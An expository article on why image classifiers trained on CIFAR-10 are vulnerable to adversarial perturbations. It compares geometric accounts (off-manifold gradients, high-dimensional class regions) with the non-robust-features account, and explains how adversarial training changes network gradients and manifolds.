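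For CIFAR-10 images, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a very low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. (The formula gives only about 11 at full dimension for the simulated radii, which lie between 6 and 30. It treats the ellipsoid as a sphere and ignores its short axes.) Even a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the L2 length of the largest perturbation that an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows. The toy model therefore explains the direction of the effect but not how small real adversarial perturbations are.

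They then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks, mostly from RobustBench: more robust networks should have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds, and those manifolds should be further from random images. Both held. The squared distance was close to zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds and about 600 for the lowest. None of the networks had been trained specifically to reduce this dimension. Samples from four of them show what the numbers mean:

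| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | What the samples look like |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43.21% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Noise |
| 60.04% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71.07% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Low dimension isn't always necessary for robustness, however. On Nakkiran's black and white squares, a classifier that averages the pixel values is very robust. Random noise averages about zero, so adding a small constant to every value can make the classifier label the noise "white", with high confidence if its logit is steep. The result is otherwise still noise, with a participation ratio near 3,072. A class can therefore fill most of the image space while staying far from the real images of another class.

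### How much of the dimension comes from the search

A million images of pure random noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The ordinary WideResNet's samples have almost the same ratio, 3,060, as one would expect if the search hardly moves and only changes the starting noise faintly. The gibberish result for CLIP fits this too. The 3,060 therefore mainly shows that almost any noise image is close to one the model confidently labels "cat". This is a finding about adversarial examples around noise more than a separate cause of them.

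This also weakens the second test. A search that moves only a short distance keeps most of its starting noise, so short distances and high dimensions will tend to occur together whatever causes them. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement from natural images and found slightly smaller distances that correlated strongly with those from noise. They did not report the dimension of the resulting samples. For an ordinary network, that dimension would probably be close to the dimension of the natural images, because the search would barely alter the images.

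Some networks are also harder to search than others. For some of the more robust ones, gradient ascent needed added noise or momentum, and for two combinations of network and class it failed altogether. The 0.9 threshold is stricter for robust networks because they typically give correctly classified test images a probability of only 60–70%. An ordinary photograph of a cat would therefore often fall outside a robust network's cat manifold.

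A different search also suggests that the class regions of ordinary networks have a high dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from training images of other classes and changed them only within a randomly chosen flat subspace. They then added dimensions to the subspace until the search could reliably reach a probability of 50% for the target class. Two flat surfaces generally meet only if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space containing them, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. If a 60-dimensional subspace is enough, for example, the class region must have about 3,012 dimensions. For an ordinary ResNet, every CIFAR-10 class region had more than 3,000 dimensions by this measure. They also found that the choice of starting image had no effect.

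But the link with robustness was reversed. Among ordinary WideResNets of different sizes, those that coped better with random noise and other image corruptions had higher-dimensional class regions. This may be because a network that keeps its answer when noise is added assigns a wider region to a class. Most of the networks in the 2026 study had undergone adversarial training, which may also teach a network to give low confidence to static. Inferring a network's robustness from the dimension of its class regions therefore requires specifying the kind of robustness and the search method.

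Estimates for natural images also vary. Fort and colleagues (2022) report 4.5, 98 or 260 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 class, depending on the measure. The 260 is a participation ratio, which the 2026 paper puts at about 10. The 98 is the number of principal directions that account for 90% of the variance, which limits the ratio to about 121 under the formula above, so the 260 can't be right. The discrepancy matters because the most robust networks have an average ratio of about 250, which would already match natural images if the 260 were correct.

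### Why attacks on robust networks resemble the target class

The same PGD attack produces very different images on an adversarially trained network. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the input gradients of such networks match what people see as important in an image. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned. With a large perturbation budget, PGD on these networks gives the image visible features of the target class.

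Changing the network can redirect the search. In the earlier example, the loss rises five times as fast away from the manifold as along it, so an L2 gradient step makes an angle of 79° with the manifold. If adversarial training reduces the off-manifold slope from 5 to 0.5 and leaves the on-manifold slope at 1, the angle falls to 27°. The attacker then has to move further to raise the loss by the same amount, and most of that movement is along directions in which real images differ.

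Srinivas and colleagues proved that this kind of robustness and this kind of gradient are equivalent for small random changes. If g is the gradient of the output f and u is noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, then f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately g·u. Its expected square is σ²‖g‖². If only the off-manifold part of the noise remains, the expected square is σ²‖g_off‖². Therefore

off-manifold share of the output's sensitivity = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

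which is also the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A network is relatively insensitive to off-manifold noise exactly when its gradient lies mostly along the manifold.

Robust training doesn't tell the network which directions are which, so something else must explain why it reduces the off-manifold slope first. Srinivas and colleagues' argument is easiest to follow for a method that penalises long gradients:

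loss on real images + λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

A classifier needs some on-manifold slope to tell real images apart, so reducing that slope raises the first term. Reducing the off-manifold slope does not raise that term, because real images don't vary in those directions.

The argument also suggests a simpler explanation for the off-manifold gradients of ordinary networks. In a linear model, every gradient descent update is a weighted sum of training images, so it can't change the off-manifold part of the random initial weights. Weight decay would remove that part, but without it, off-manifold gradients might partly be left over from initialisation. Shamir and colleagues argue instead that training creates them. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for deep networks, which are not linear.

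Their experiments on CIFAR-10 fit the argument. They trained ResNet-18s with several methods, including L2 adversarial training with PGD, and gradually increased the strength of the robustness term. At first the networks became less sensitive to off-manifold changes while their on-manifold sensitivity stayed about the same. With a stronger term, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped sharply. The networks' gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model when the term was of intermediate strength and the networks were still accurate.

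In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) passed L2 PGD examples through a VAE-GAN and used the change in each image to estimate its distance from the generator's manifold. Examples made on adversarially trained networks lay closer to the manifold than those made on ordinary networks, and training with a larger perturbation budget brought them closer still. Kim and colleagues suggest that ordinary training tilts the decision boundary along directions in which the data vary little, and that adversarial training removes the tilt. They confirmed this only on a two-dimensional toy dataset.

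However, natural-looking gradients can be misleading. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) warns that claims about robust networks matching human vision are based mostly on visualisations. Kim and colleagues note that some methods for explaining a network's decisions produce sharp pictures that have little to do with them. So they removed the pixels that the gradient marked as most important, retrained a classifier, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Gradients from networks trained against stronger attacks generally identified pixels that were more useful for classification, so the improvement isn't only in how the gradients look.

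### What the most robust networks still get wrong

A participation ratio of 250 is far below 3,060 but still about 25 times that of natural images. Most samples from the perceptual manifolds of robust networks still look like noise, and the recognisable ones come from the few classes with the lowest dimension. A network that classifies 71% of test images correctly under attack can still label some noise images as trucks with high confidence.

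There are too many remaining directions, and they are also the wrong ones. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions in which the samples vary with those of real images of the same class. In the most robust networks, the match was only slightly better than chance. In natural images, power falls roughly with the square of spatial frequency, so broad shapes carry much more power than fine detail. Samples from ordinary networks have equal power at all frequencies, like static. Samples from robust networks are closer to the natural pattern but don't match it.

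Adversarial training can also worsen how a network represents clean images. In *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, Rajput (2026) trained a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and measured the average distance between its representations of images in the same class, divided by the average distance between class centres. PGD training reduced the network's overall sensitivity to input changes by more than 90%, but raised this ratio from 1.09 to 1.35, so the classes overlapped more. With standard training, the network was only about 70% accurate, so stronger networks may behave differently.

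### Off the manifold, but shared and learnable

PGD examples can leave the manifold of natural images and still fool other networks, and new networks trained on them can still learn about real classes. This is possible because real images don't lie exactly on the surfaces that researchers use to approximate the manifold.

Suppose each image has two inputs. The first varies widely and describes the visible shape. The second is a faint texture, which averages 0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats, with a standard deviation of 0.01 within each class. Any method that summarises the data with one dimension will keep the shape, and every image will lie very close to the resulting line. Yet the sign of the texture alone identifies the class 97.7% of the time.

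An attacker can lower a dog's texture by 0.04, which gives it the texture of an average cat. The perturbation is perpendicular to the approximate manifold, so it is entirely off-manifold when measured by distance. But it also contains a pattern that predicts real cats. The perturbation will therefore fool other networks that use the texture, and a new network trained on the altered pictures with their new labels can learn the pattern.

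Ilyas and colleagues (2019) would call the texture a non-robust feature, since features along directions with little variation are the easiest to reverse. An autoencoder or a principal-component analysis leaves out those same directions, so much of what geometric papers call off-manifold can be what Ilyas and colleagues call a feature. Shamir and colleagues also associate off-manifold directions with non-robust features, and describe the two accounts as complementary.

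The word "manifold" also refers to different sets of images. When PGD alters a photo of a dog until the network confidently classifies it as a frog, the result is off the manifold of natural images but on the network's perceptual manifold for frogs. Srinivas and colleagues add a "signal manifold", which covers only the parts of an image that bear on its label. If lawns are equally common behind dogs and cats, a change to the lawn behind a dog can leave the signal manifold while staying on the data manifold.

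Neither geometric account explains by itself why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Either a steep slope away from the manifold or a class region that fills most of the space puts an adversarial example near every image, but the examples for two networks could lie in unrelated directions. Shamir and colleagues leave transfer as an open problem.

A toy dataset by Tsipras and colleagues has one input that matches the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only slightly correlated with it. If there are 10,000 of these weak inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. Shifting every weak input by 0.06 toward the other class's mean makes their average predict the wrong class. Classifiers trained on separate samples of the data learn to use the same weak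 inputs, so they are vulnerable to the same shift.

The CIFAR-10 autoencoder leaves 2,944 off-manifold directions. Some may contain faint predictive patterns, while others reflect only one network's random weights. Nakkiran's attack seems to find the network-specific directions. An example's distance from the manifold doesn't show which kind it uses, so we can't use that distance to predict whether the example will transfer.

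Some of the claims conflict. Shamir's reading of the relabelling experiment works even if real images have no off-manifold variation. If the perturbations are entirely off-manifold, the feature account requires real images to have off-manifold variation that predicts their labels. One could test this by training a network on relabelled PGD examples, then removing the off-manifold part of ordinary images and measuring the network's accuracy on them. In Shamir's account the network should do about as well as on the unmodified images, since the images stay at height 0, while in the feature account its accuracy should fall sharply. The test would be meaningful only if an ordinary network could still classify the modified images, which would require a much more accurate autoencoder than the ones described here.

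The accounts also disagree about what adversarial training changes. Ilyas and colleagues hold that it makes a network use different features, while Shamir and colleagues hold that it deepens the dimples in the boundary but otherwise leaves it much the same. The drop in participation ratio from about 3,060 to 250 counts against the dimple account, at least far from real images, because deeper dimples around photographs wouldn't stop a network from confidently labelling static. Close to photographs, the evidence is less clear. When Ilyas and colleagues made relabelled examples on a robust network, a new model learned little from the perturbations, as one would expect if the robust network no longer used non-robust features. But their budget of 0.5 may also have been too small to push many images through deeper dimples.
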